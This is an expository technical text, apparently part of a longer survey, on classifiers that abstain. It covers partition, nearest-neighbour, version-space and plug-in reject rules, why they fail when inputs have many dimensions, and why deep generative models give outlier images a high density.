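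When a cube is empty, the estimator uses the average label of the whole training set. If 95% of all training labels are positive, the empty cube counts as 95% positive and the classifier would normally answer. This does little harm under the paper's assumption that inputs have some minimum density everywhere, because empty cubes become rare as the training set grows. Real data often leave large parts of the input space empty, and the classifier can then answer confidently in cubes where it has no training examples.

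### A tree of cells

A fixed grid uses as many labels on a cell where the answer is obvious as on a cell near the threshold that inputs fall into equally often. *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) avoids this with an algorithm that chooses which inputs to have labelled, up to a fixed number, and splits cells only where it needs more detail.

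Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ is positive, and $c$ the cost of abstaining. The ideal classifier answers "negative" if $\eta(x)$ is below $c$, "positive" if it is above $1-c$, and abstains in between. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a single cell that covers the whole input space.
2. For each cell, it computes the interval $\hat\eta \pm (e + V)$. Here $\hat\eta$ is the share of positive labels, $e$ is the margin for counting noise, and $V$ is an upper limit on how much $\eta$ can vary inside a cell of that size. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far.
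3. It marks a cell as settled if the interval contains neither $c$ nor $1-c$. The whole cell then calls for the same decision, which may be to abstain.
4. Among the unsettled cells, it picks the one with the widest interval.
5. If $e$ is smaller than $V$, it splits that cell in two, up to a maximum depth, and both halves inherit the bounds. Otherwise it requests one more label from the cell.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

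The splitting condition compares the two sources of error, $e$ and $V$. While $e is larger, another label helps most. Once $e$ falls below $V$, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation inside the cell. More labels cannot reduce that variation, so the algorithm splits the cell into smaller ones.

For example, suppose inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and $V$ is 0.8 for the whole line and halves with each split. If $e$ is the 95% Hoeffding margin, the algorithm splits the first cell after 3 labels. Cells with $V = 0.4$ need 12 labels before they split, cells with $V = 0.2$ need 47, and cells with $V = 0.1$ need 185.

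Allowing for variation changes the decisions in the hand-worked table. With 185 labels and $V = 0.1$, the interval around 0.95 runs from 0.75 to 1, and the one around 0.65 runs from 0.45 to 0.85. Both contain 0.8, so the algorithm can't yet decide either cell and will split each one when it reaches it. If a half with $V = 0.05$ then has 185 labels with the same frequency as its original cell, its interval lies just above 0.8 when that frequency is 0.95 and just below 0.8 when it is 0.65, so the algorithm can answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

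The algorithm by Shekhar and colleagues uses a much wider margin than a 95% Hoeffding interval. With 95% intervals on 1,000 cells, as many as 50 could be wrong on average, so they make the intervals hold for all cells at all steps simultaneously. They also use a looser form of Hoeffding's inequality. By step 10,000 of a run with a budget of 10,000 labels, a cell would need about 7,700 labels to reach a margin of 0.1. The formula is useful for proving how the error shrinks, but someone building a real system would probably want tighter intervals.

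$V$ is also hard to set because it depends on how smooth $\eta$ is, which users rarely know. The paper gives a version that estimates the variation from the labels, but this requires a further assumption about how $\eta$ behaves across the tree.

If a cell is still unsettled when the budget runs out, the algorithm answers instead of abstaining. It labels a cell positive if the upper end of the interval is above $1-c$, and otherwise negative if the lower end is below $c$. It abstains only if the whole interval lies between the two thresholds. As long as its intervals are correct, it therefore never rejects an input that the ideal classifier would answer. With a large enough budget, answering in the unsettled cells adds little expected loss. Their intervals are narrow, so $\eta$ must be close to a threshold, where answering and abstaining have almost the same expected loss.

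Cells without data are more worrying. When the algorithm has to choose from a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs, a cell can run out of them. The algorithm then discards the cell and labels it positive, a choice that Shekhar and colleagues call arbitrary. They prove that discarded cells are unlikely to contain more than $1/n$ of future inputs, where $n$ is the label budget, but the pool has to be larger than $2n^3$, which is two million inputs for 100 labels. The proof also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the pool. Under covariate shift, many inputs could land in discarded cells and get a positive label without any evidence. Rejecting those cells would be a simple change and seems safer for a deployed system.

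### Requiring the neighbours to agree

In *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, Hellman (1970) analysed a rule that needs no grid. It finds the $k$ training examples nearest to the input and assigns a label only if at least $k'$ of them have it. With $k = 5$ and $k' = 4$, it accepts a vote of four to one and rejects a vote of three to two. This is still a partition rule, because all inputs with the same $k$ nearest examples form a region and get the same decision. The training data determine the boundaries of these regions.

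The ratio $k'/k$, the fraction of neighbours that must agree, works like the threshold in Chow's rule. *A Generalization of the k-NN Rule* (Tomek, 1976) showed that requiring a fixed number of votes approximates the rule with the lowest expected cost for a corresponding threshold, and derived the relationship between the number of votes and the threshold. With an abstention cost of 0.2, a natural choice is to require 80% of the neighbours to agree.

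Small values of $k$ make the decision noisy. Suppose the label probability is 0.65 throughout the neighbourhood, so the classifier should abstain. A rule that requires four votes out of five will still answer 48% of the time, because small samples are often lopsided. Requiring 40 out of 50 reduces this to 1.6%. But 50 neighbours extend further from the input, where the label probability may be different. Choosing the size of a cell involves the same trade-off.

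Requiring agreement can help even with very few neighbours. Hellman starts from the known result that, with unlimited data, a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. If one label has probability 0.9 around the input, the best classifier errs 10% of the time and the single-neighbour rule 18%. Answering only when the two nearest neighbours agree gives 82% coverage and an error rate of about 11% on those answers. Hellman bounded the error of the general rule in terms of the best achievable error, but El-Yaniv and Wiener note that this bound holds only as the training set grows without limit.

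The rule can reject an input whose neighbours have mixed labels. Unlike a cell, a neighbourhood is never empty, because it grows until it contains $k$ examples. The rule therefore needs a separate limit on distance to reject an input far from all the training data, as do the nearest-neighbour estimates of label probability.

### Answering where all the candidates agree

Rules based on cells or neighbourhoods rely on nearby labels. Agreement rules can also use distant labels, because they assume that the true labelling belongs to a known class of hypotheses, such as all straight-line boundaries. The hypotheses in this class that classify every training example correctly form the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error rule, the consistent selective strategy, rejects an input unless every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label.

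For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line, with negative labels to the left of some unknown cut and positive labels to the right. The largest negative training example is at 0.42 and the smallest positive one is at 0.47. Any cut between them fits the data, so the classifier abstains between 0.42 and 0.47 and predicts everywhere else.

These answers are never wrong if the labels are free of noise and the true labelling is in the class. The true labelling then fits every training example, so it remains in the version space, and wherever all the remaining hypotheses agree, they agree with it. No strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs. A strategy that answered an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagree could be wrong, because either hypothesis could be the true labelling.

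The rule treats unfamiliar inputs differently than a grid does. In the example, it labels an input at 10 as positive even if no training example is larger than 1, because every possible cut gives that label. With a straight-line boundary in two dimensions, the disputed region is narrow where training examples lie close to both sides of the boundary and widens further out, where lines that fit the data can diverge. An input far from the classifier's boundary can therefore still be in dispute, which is one reason the best rejection region here differs from the one obtained by thresholding the distance to the boundary.

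El-Yaniv and Wiener found a practical way to apply the rule to linear classifiers without listing all the hypotheses. Their method adds the input to the training set as a positive example and checks whether some linear boundary still separates the two classes, then repeats the check with the input as a negative example. If both versions are separable, two hypotheses that fit the original training data disagree about the input, and the classifier abstains. If only one is separable, the classifier predicts the label used in that version.

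In the noise-free setting, the same test can improve other rejection rules by accepting any input they would reject if every classifier in the version space gives it the same label. These extra answers are certain to be right, so they raise coverage without adding errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener used this to improve the risk-coverage curve of the common rule that rejects inputs close to a linear boundary.

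The main weakness is still low coverage. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example of a linear classifier, the positive inputs lie on one circular arc and the negative inputs on another, with the two arcs bulging towards each other and a straight line passing between them. The region that all lines fitting the training examples classify as positive lies inside a polygon whose corners are training examples on the positive arc. The arc touches this polygon only at the corners, so a new positive input almost certainly falls outside it. The same is true of the negative arc, so the rule rejects essentially every new input, however many training examples it has. A classifier that accepted a small risk of error could answer most of them.

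### What label noise does to agreement

One wrong label can remove the true hypothesis from the version space. Suppose the true cut in the earlier example is at 0.45, and someone has recorded a negative example at 0.44 as positive. Only cuts between 0.42 and 0.44 now fit the data. All of them label an input at 0.445 as positive, so the classifier gives the wrong answer rather than rejecting the input. If the mislabeled example had been at 0.2, no cut would fit all the examples and the version space would be empty.

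Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, describe a remedy called the low-error selective strategy, or LESS. It keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, even if it misclassifies some examples, and answers where all of these agree. For $m$ training examples, the permitted gap in training error is

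$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d) + \ln(8/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of hypotheses is, and it equals 1 for cuts on a line. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is about 0.21.

This can make LESS reject many inputs. When inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the best cut in the middle and 10% of labels wrong at random, LESS rejects about 52% of inputs. Without noise, it still rejects about 41%. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version, ILESS, allows a smaller gap when the lowest training error is small. In the same example, it rejects about 17% with noise and 4% without. Their analysis of ILESS also drops an assumption about the noise that earlier coverage guarantees for LESS needed.

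Noise also weakens the guarantee. With high probability, every accepted answer matches that of the best hypothesis in the class, but that hypothesis can be wrong. In the example with 10% noise, 10% of the accepted answers disagree with the recorded labels. Suppose instead that only 60% of inputs to the right of the cut are positive. With enough data, all the near-best cuts would agree on "positive" there, and the classifier would answer with a 40% error rate. Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2 would reject all those inputs. An agreement rule abstains when the data don't determine which hypothesis is best, a form of epistemic uncertainty, and it can completely miss ambiguity in the labels.

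Checking for agreement is harder when labels are noisy. The classifier can find the hypothesis with the lowest training error, then the one with the lowest training error among those that give the new input a different label. If the second hypothesis has a much higher training error than the first, the near-best hypotheses agree on the input and the classifier can label it. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this search is difficult, although heuristics can approximate it.

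*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) avoids both problems by keeping a set of candidate functions for the label probability $\eta(x)$ instead of a set of classifiers. The set contains every function whose squared error on the training labels is close to the lowest. The smallest and largest values of these functions at an input form an interval, much like the interval for a cell, but based on the entire training set. The algorithm finds these intervals by solving regression problems, which is often much easier than searching for the classifier with the fewest errors. The guarantee assumes that the true $\eta$ is one of the candidates.

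With an abstention cost of 0.2, their classifier abstains only if the whole interval lies between 0.2 and 0.8. It rejects an input whose interval runs from 0.55 to 0.75, where the labels are clearly mixed. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the algorithm requests a label during training. Like the tree of cells, it responds to a lack of evidence by collecting more labels, which works while someone can still supply them. After training, the classifier gives its best guess for such an input without warning the user.

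## Why do density and partition rules fail when inputs have many dimensions?

The examples so far had one or two coordinates, where a few hundred labels provide a lot of information. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). For such inputs, density and partition rules either reject almost everything or rank inputs by a score that is only weakly related to errors. Four separate effects cause this: cells end up empty, estimates improve very slowly with more data, distances become nearly equal, and the region where all candidate classifiers agree shrinks.

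### Most cells are empty

Measuring a label frequency to within 0.1 takes 185 examples per cell, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 are enough for about 270 cells. Halving each of eight axes makes 256 cells, and halving a ninth would leave only about 98 images per cell, even if the images were spread evenly. The training set therefore supports two bins on each of eight axes, and the rule has to leave out the other 3,064 numbers in the image. Halving every axis would make $2^{3072}$ cells.

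If the rule splits each of 20 axes in half, it has about a million cells, and 50,000 evenly spread images can occupy at most 5% of them. At least 95% of new inputs then land in an empty cell, so a rule that abstains in empty cells rejects nearly everything. The grid estimator of Shekhar and colleagues instead assigns empty cells the overall average label. This gives at least 95% of inputs the same score, so the score can't be used to identify which of them the rule is likely to get wrong.

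Larger cells can hold enough labels, but when inputs have many dimensions, each cell spans almost the full range of every coordinate, so its average is no longer local. If the data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 185 of the 50,000 examples must have 0.37% of the volume. Its sides are 6% as long as the full axes with two coordinates, 57% as long with ten, and 99.8% as long with 3,072.

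Splitting cells only where necessary has the same problem in high dimensions. In one dimension, a single split halves the possible variation inside a cell, but in ten dimensions the algorithm has to split along every coordinate to do the same, which turns one cell into 1,024.

### More data helps very slowly

Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with Reject Option*, analysed how fast plug-in rules approach the ideal rule as the training set grows. A plug-in rule applies Chow's rule to an estimate of the label probability $\eta(x)$. Its excess risk is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the ideal rule.

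The analysis needs two assumptions. The first is smoothness, which means that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities:

$$|\eta(x) - \eta(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

With $\beta = 1$, moving a given distance changes $\eta$ by at most $L$ times that distance. The second is a margin assumption, which limits how many inputs have a label probability close to a threshold $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is either $c$ or $1-c$:

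$$P(|\eta(X) - \gamma| \le t) \le C\,t^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this imposes no restriction. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the distance from the threshold halves the upper bound on the share of inputs within that distance.

The rate then follows in a few steps. A cube of side $h$ in $d$ dimensions holds roughly $nh^d$ of the $n$ examples, so the counting noise is about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The label probability varies by about $h^\beta$ inside the cube. The two errors balance when $h$ is about $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, which makes the estimation error $e$ about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. An error of this size can change the decision only where $\eta$ is within $e$ of a threshold. The share of such inputs is at most about $e^\alpha$, and a wrong decision there costs at most $e$. Multiplying the two gives an excess risk of about

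$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}$$

This argument omits logarithmic factors and assumes that the density of inputs never falls below some positive level. Without that assumption, the rate that Shekhar and colleagues quote for plug-in rules has an extra $\alpha\beta$ in the denominator of the exponent, which makes it slower.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the exponent is $-1/(2+d)$, so halving the excess risk takes $2^{2+d}$ times as much data. This multiplier is 16 with two coordinates, 4,096 with ten, and a 926-digit number with 3,072. If 1,000 examples gave an excess risk of 0.10 with ten coordinates, reaching 0.05 would take about four million examples.

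Shekhar and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate on every problem that satisfies the two assumptions, even if it can choose which inputs to have labelled. In their proof, they divide part of the input space into small cubes and add a small bump in each that pushes the label probability just above or just below a threshold. The learner has to study each cube separately, because it cannot infer a bump's direction from the labels in other cubes. With cubes of side 0.1, a full grid has 100 cubes in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten dimensions.

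Excess risk can fall faster on easier problems. With $\alpha = 1$, halving it in ten dimensions takes 64 times as much data instead of 4,096 times. Choosing which points to label can reduce this further, to about 45 times, because the algorithm can concentrate on the region where $\eta$ is close to a threshold. But if $\eta$ crosses a threshold anywhere, that region contains a surface with $d-1$ dimensions, so choosing the points removes at most about one dimension.

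*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) showed that plug-in classifiers can converge faster than $1/n$. With $\beta = 1$ in the formula above, this requires $\alpha > d+1$. For example, with ten coordinates, $\alpha = 12$ and $C = 1$, at most one input in a trillion can have a label probability within 0.1 of a threshold.

Extra smoothness can also help. If $\eta$ is smooth enough for $\beta = 10$, the same formula with $\alpha = 0$ and ten coordinates gives an exponent of $-1/3$, and halving the excess risk takes only eight times as much data. Shekhar and colleagues note that label functions this smooth require fitting a polynomial around each input instead of taking an average. A polynomial of degree nine in ten variables has 92,378 coefficients, so each fit would need more examples than CIFAR-100 contains.

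Density estimates deteriorate in a similar way. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions and a kernel estimator with normal bumps of width $h$ estimates the density at the centre. Its mean squared error, relative to the square of the true density, is exactly

$$\big[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\big]^2 + \frac{1}{n}\Big[\big(h^2(h^2+2)\big)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\Big]$$

The first term comes from blurring and the second from having few examples. Silverman's 1986 textbook, *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, lists the sample sizes needed to bring this error below 0.1 with the best choice of $h$. It takes 19 examples in two dimensions, but 842,000 in ten. Even with an error of 0.1, the estimate is typically off by about a third.

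| Coordinates | Side of a cube with 185 of 50,000 examples, as a share of each axis | Data needed to halve the excess risk ($\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0$) | Examples needed to estimate the density at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 16 times as much | 19 |
| 5 | 33% | 128 times as much | 768 |
| 10 | 57% | 4,096 times as much | 842,000 |
| 20 | 76% | 4.2 million times as much | 19 trillion |

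The normal density is highest at the centre, but in high dimensions very few examples lie near it. The share of examples within one unit of the centre falls from about 39% in two dimensions to about one in 5,800 in ten dimensions.

### Distances become nearly equal

Nearest-neighbour rules never run out of neighbours, but the neighbours become less informative. Take two independent points from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. Their squared distance is a sum of $d$ independent terms, with mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. The relative variation is therefore

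$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

This is 100% for $d = 2$ and about 2.6% for $d = 3{,}072$. With 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, the farthest point from a typical new input is only about 10% farther away than the nearest. In two dimensions, it is usually hundreds of times as far away as the nearest.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved that the distances to the nearest and farthest points approach each other as dimensions increase, under much broader conditions than independent coordinates. In experiments on real and synthetic data, they found that the effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* concludes that finding the nearest neighbour quickly has little practical value if that neighbour is not meaningful.

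Nearly equal distances are harmful when the remaining differences are mostly noise. Suppose the two classes on a line have means of −1 and +1, and we add 3,071 standard normal coordinates unrelated to the label. For an input whose first coordinate is 1, the +1 label has a probability of 0.88. The input's squared distance to a training example of the −1 class is on average 4 greater than to one of the +1 class, but noise gives these squared distances a standard deviation of about 136. With 50,000 training examples, the nearest one belongs to the +1 class only about 53% of the time.

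The ideal classifier would be wrong only 12% of the time at this input, so Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2 would always answer it. A rule that requires 40 of the 50 nearest neighbours to agree answers it less than once in 10,000 times. A rule that requires four out of five to agree answers about 38% of the time, and about 42% of those answers are wrong. Always answering with the majority label of the five would be wrong 46% of the time, so this rule gives up most of its coverage for a very small reduction in its error rate.

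Rejecting novel inputs by their distance from the training data also works poorly in many dimensions. Suppose a faulty sensor shifts one of 3,072 standard normal coordinates to 10, a value that is obviously abnormal when that coordinate is viewed alone. The fault adds about 99 to the input's average squared distance from the training data, but among ordinary inputs this average has a standard deviation of about 78. About one ordinary input in ten is therefore at least as far from the data as a typical input with this fault, and a distance threshold that catches the typical faulty input also rejects those ordinary ones.

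Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, object that the case against nearest neighbours relies on assumptions that are too restrictive. Arithmetic supports them when the classes form well-separated clusters. If two classes differ by half a standard deviation in each of the 3,072 coordinates, the average squared distance to the other class is 768 greater, far more than the noise of 136, and the nearest neighbours almost always have the right label. Extra coordinates help if they carry enough information about the label. But in raw photographs, many pixels show the background or the lighting, and pixel-by-pixel comparison weights those differences as heavily as differences in the object.

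### Candidates disagree about almost everything

Agreement rules can accept an input with no training examples nearby, but only if there are enough examples overall to determine its label. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error rule for linear classifiers accepts an input only when all linear boundaries that fit the training data give it the same label. In $d$ dimensions, a linear boundary can produce any labelling of $d+1$ points, unless the points line up in a special way. So with $d$ or fewer training examples, one boundary that fits the data labels the new input positive and another labels it negative. CIFAR images have 3,072 dimensions, so the rule would normally reject every new image until it had more than 3,072 training examples.

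El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved a guarantee for larger training sets. If the labels have no noise, a linear boundary separates the classes, and the inputs come from a fixed number of normal distributions, then for a fixed level of confidence the coverage after $m$ examples is at least

$$1 - O\!\left(\frac{(\log m)^{d^2}}{m}\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that only some training examples restrict the possible boundaries. These all lie at corners of the convex hull of their class, the smallest convex shape that contains all its examples. The expected number of corners grows at most in proportion to $(\log m)^{d-1}$. The region of agreement has flat faces, and the upper bound on their number rises steeply with both the number of corners and the dimension. More faces make the region's shape more complicated, so it takes more examples to guarantee that new inputs will fall inside it.

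If we ignore the constants, the guarantee becomes positive once the number of examples $m$ exceeds $(\ln m)^{d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This requires about 5,500 examples with two coordinates, about 25 trillion with three and about $10^{281}$ with ten. The bound also contains a factor that depends on the required confidence. For 95% confidence with ten coordinates, this factor is nearly 300 million.

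These figures limit only the coverage that El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee, and the actual coverage may be much higher. The shape of the distribution can also make coverage low, even with few dimensions. In their example of two arcs, the inputs have only two dimensions, yet the rule rejects essentially everything.

Another of their results gives a lower bound on error for every selective classifier, including those that accept some errors. The bound depends on the VC dimension, which is $d+1$ for linear boundaries. For 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, there is a distribution for which any selective classifier with 90% coverage has an error rate of at least 16% with a probability of at least one in four. With 50,000 examples, the bound no longer rules out zero errors at 90% coverage. The number of examples needed for the bound to allow zero errors grows only in proportion to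 the dimension, whereas the rates for smooth label functions require exponentially more data as the dimension grows.

### Data can be simpler than their coordinates suggest

Photographs occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. If a camera circles one object under a lamp of varying brightness, each image has thousands of pixel values, but the images differ only in the camera's angle and the lamp's brightness. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, which is two for these images.

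Kpotufe proved in 2011 that nearest-neighbour regression, which estimates $\eta(x)$ by averaging the labels of nearby examples, converges at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension around $x$ instead of the number of coordinates. The user doesn't need to know this dimension or find the surface on which the data lie, because distances between nearby examples already depend on that dimension. Similarly, if normally distributed inputs vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the standard deviation of their squared distances is about 32% of the mean, however many coordinates the inputs have.

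This is a strong reply to the most extreme figures, since the data don't have to fill $2^{3072}$ cells. But even a low intrinsic dimension may still be too high for these rules. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, halving the excess risk takes 32 times as much data when the intrinsic dimension is 3, and 4.2 million times as much when it is 20. If 50,000 examples fill a 20-dimensional cube evenly, there is one example for every smaller cube with sides 58% as long as the full cube's. Ordinary new inputs are then far from their nearest training example, so an outlier has to be even farther away to stand out.

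The labels can have a simple structure even if the inputs do not. Shekhar and colleagues consider label probabilities of the form

$$\eta(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \psi(\langle x, w \rangle)$$

where $\langle x, w \rangle$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates and $\psi$ is an increasing function. Logistic regression has this form. The learner can then find the weights by solving $d-1$ separate two-dimensional problems. If $\psi$ is also smooth enough, learning the weights to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $((d-1)/\epsilon)^3$ labels. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels in any dimension, but going from 2 to 3,072 coordinates still multiplies the number by about 29 billion. Shekhar and colleagues expect that a modified algorithm could do better.

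Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, obtain a milder dependence on dimension by asking for less. Their user sets a separate limit on the errors in each of two classes, such as missing at most 1% of sick patients and falsely flagging at most 5% of healthy ones. The learner picks one region for each class from a given family of regions, such as all those with a linear boundary, and abstains where the two overlap. The best possible guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors, is that the classifier rejects more inputs than the best pair of regions in the family by a share of about

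$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{n}}$$

Kalan and colleagues proved that a learner can achieve this rate while staying close to the error limits, and that no learner can do better for every distribution. Because the dimension is no longer in the exponent, quadrupling the data is enough to halve the excess. For linear regions with 3,072 coordinates and 50,000 examples, the formula gives an excess of about 0.25, ignoring constants. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 1.2 million examples, which is large but feasible.

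The comparison is only with the best pair in the chosen family. If no pair of linear regions can meet the error limits without rejecting 60% of inputs, the learner's rejection rate will approach 60%, even if Chow's rule would reject only 5%. A richer family might contain a better pair, but its VC dimension would usually be higher. The method also makes no provision for novel inputs and may give the first class's label to an input that falls outside both regions.

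Kalan and colleagues give an example in which requiring errors strictly below the error limits forces a deterministic classifier to reject every input, even though the best pair that exactly meets the limits rejects none. They deal with this by randomly replacing a class's learned region with the whole input space some of the time. If the learned region has an error rate of 6% and the limit is 5%, using the region five times out of six lowers the average error rate to 5% but increases abstention.

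### What a change of coordinates could do

Shekhar and colleagues point out that a linear rule can describe very complicated boundaries when applied to suitable features instead of the raw inputs. This makes it attractive to learn such features first and then use them to decide which inputs to reject. In the example with 3,071 noise coordinates, a feature that recovered the first coordinate would raise the share of neighbours with the +1 label from 53% back to 88%, and all the rules that work in one dimension would work again.

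Such a feature is hard to find. One always exists in principle, because $\eta(x)$ is a single number that contains everything Chow's rule needs, but estimating $\eta(x)$ is the original problem. The lower bound of Shekhar and colleagues covers every algorithm, including deep networks, so no network can learn all smooth label functions of 3,072 coordinates from a realistic amount of data. A network can do much better on photographs only if their labels have structure beyond smoothness and training finds that structure. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

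A feature that is perfect for labelling may be useless for detecting novelty. For example, a feature that keeps only the first coordinate has the same value whether the other 3,071 sensors are working or broken.

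## Can deep generative models supply a usable density?

Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators need so many examples because they assume little beyond smoothness. A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to produce new examples like its training data, and its architecture builds in stronger assumptions, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Some of these models can calculate a density for any image. They generate convincing pictures after training on tens of thousands of examples, so researchers had reason to hope that they could supply the density a rejection rule needs.

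### How a network assigns a density to an image

An autoregressive model takes the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A normalising flow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn the image into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ until the lists for the training images look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The density of an image is then

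$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f(x) = 2x$ on a line, an interval of width 0.1 becomes one of width 0.2 with the same probability in it, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $f(x)$.

The determinant of a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix is slow to compute in general, so flows such as RealNVP and Glow use coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for each of the others. Its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

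Papers in this field call the density of an input its likelihood, and often report it in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean a higher density. A model that gives each of 256 brightness levels equal probability would get 8 bits per dimension.

### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one set of images and measured the density it assigned to another. The image sets included CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers), FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

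| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles assigned a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap of 1.075 bits per pixel value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image, so the density of a typical house number picture is about $10^{994}$ times as high.

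Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and with a variational autoencoder, which only approximates the density. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped. But the effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

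The usual measure of outlier detection is AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random outlier. An uninformative score gets 0.5. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers. A density threshold would keep most of the SVHN house numbers and reject the CIFAR-10 photographs.

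### Why can an outlier have a high density?

One explanation is that, in high dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability. A standard normal distribution with 3,072 coordinates has its highest density at the origin, about $10^{657}$ times the density at a distance of 55. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin, because the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$. These samples lie in the typical set, the region where the log-density is close to its average.

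Inputs with the same mean but a standard deviation 10% smaller lie about 50 from the origin. The standard normal would practically never produce a sample there, but its density there is about $10^{127}$ times higher than at its own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 in this way. The two datasets have similar average colours, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. The researchers also raised the density of both sets of images by fading them towards grey.

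Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, 2021) object that this treats images of house numbers as possible but rare draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They think it more plausible that the distribution would never produce such an image. The true density at that image would then be zero, and the model's high density would be an estimation error.

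Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what the coupling layers learn. A layer raises the density when it can accurately predict the values it changes from the values it leaves alone, and neighbouring pixels are usually enough to do this. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Images with large patches of one colour are especially easy to predict, which explains why simple images get high densities.

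To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow bottleneck in the coupling layers so that they could no longer copy local detail. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher density than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. High dimension alone can't be the cause, since flows worked much better on 1,792 features from a trained network, with an AUROC of 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

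Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox through intrinsic dimension. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over a flat sheet and 0.1% along a line. Both have a width of 1 in their long directions and a thickness of 0.0001 in the others. The density at the centre of the line is then ten times that at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from the line. Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can give them a very high density but almost no probability.

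They reject poor model fit as an explanation, partly because flows can also give outliers a higher density than the flows' own samples. But a tiny estimation error is enough to give outliers that higher density. A mixture could draw from the SVHN Glow with probability $10^{-100}$ and otherwise from the CIFAR-10 Glow. It would practically never generate an SVHN image, and its fit to CIFAR-10 would be practically unchanged. The weight would add only about 0.11 bits per dimension to the SVHN Glow's 2.057 on SVHN, so SVHN images would still have a density around $10^{1201}$ times that of CIFAR-10 images.

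Training on CIFAR-10 can do little to correct an error like this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that one can make the density arbitrarily high at any finite set of outliers without changing it at any training example. The architecture therefore strongly influences which outliers receive high density, and for flows those are images with smooth patches of colour.

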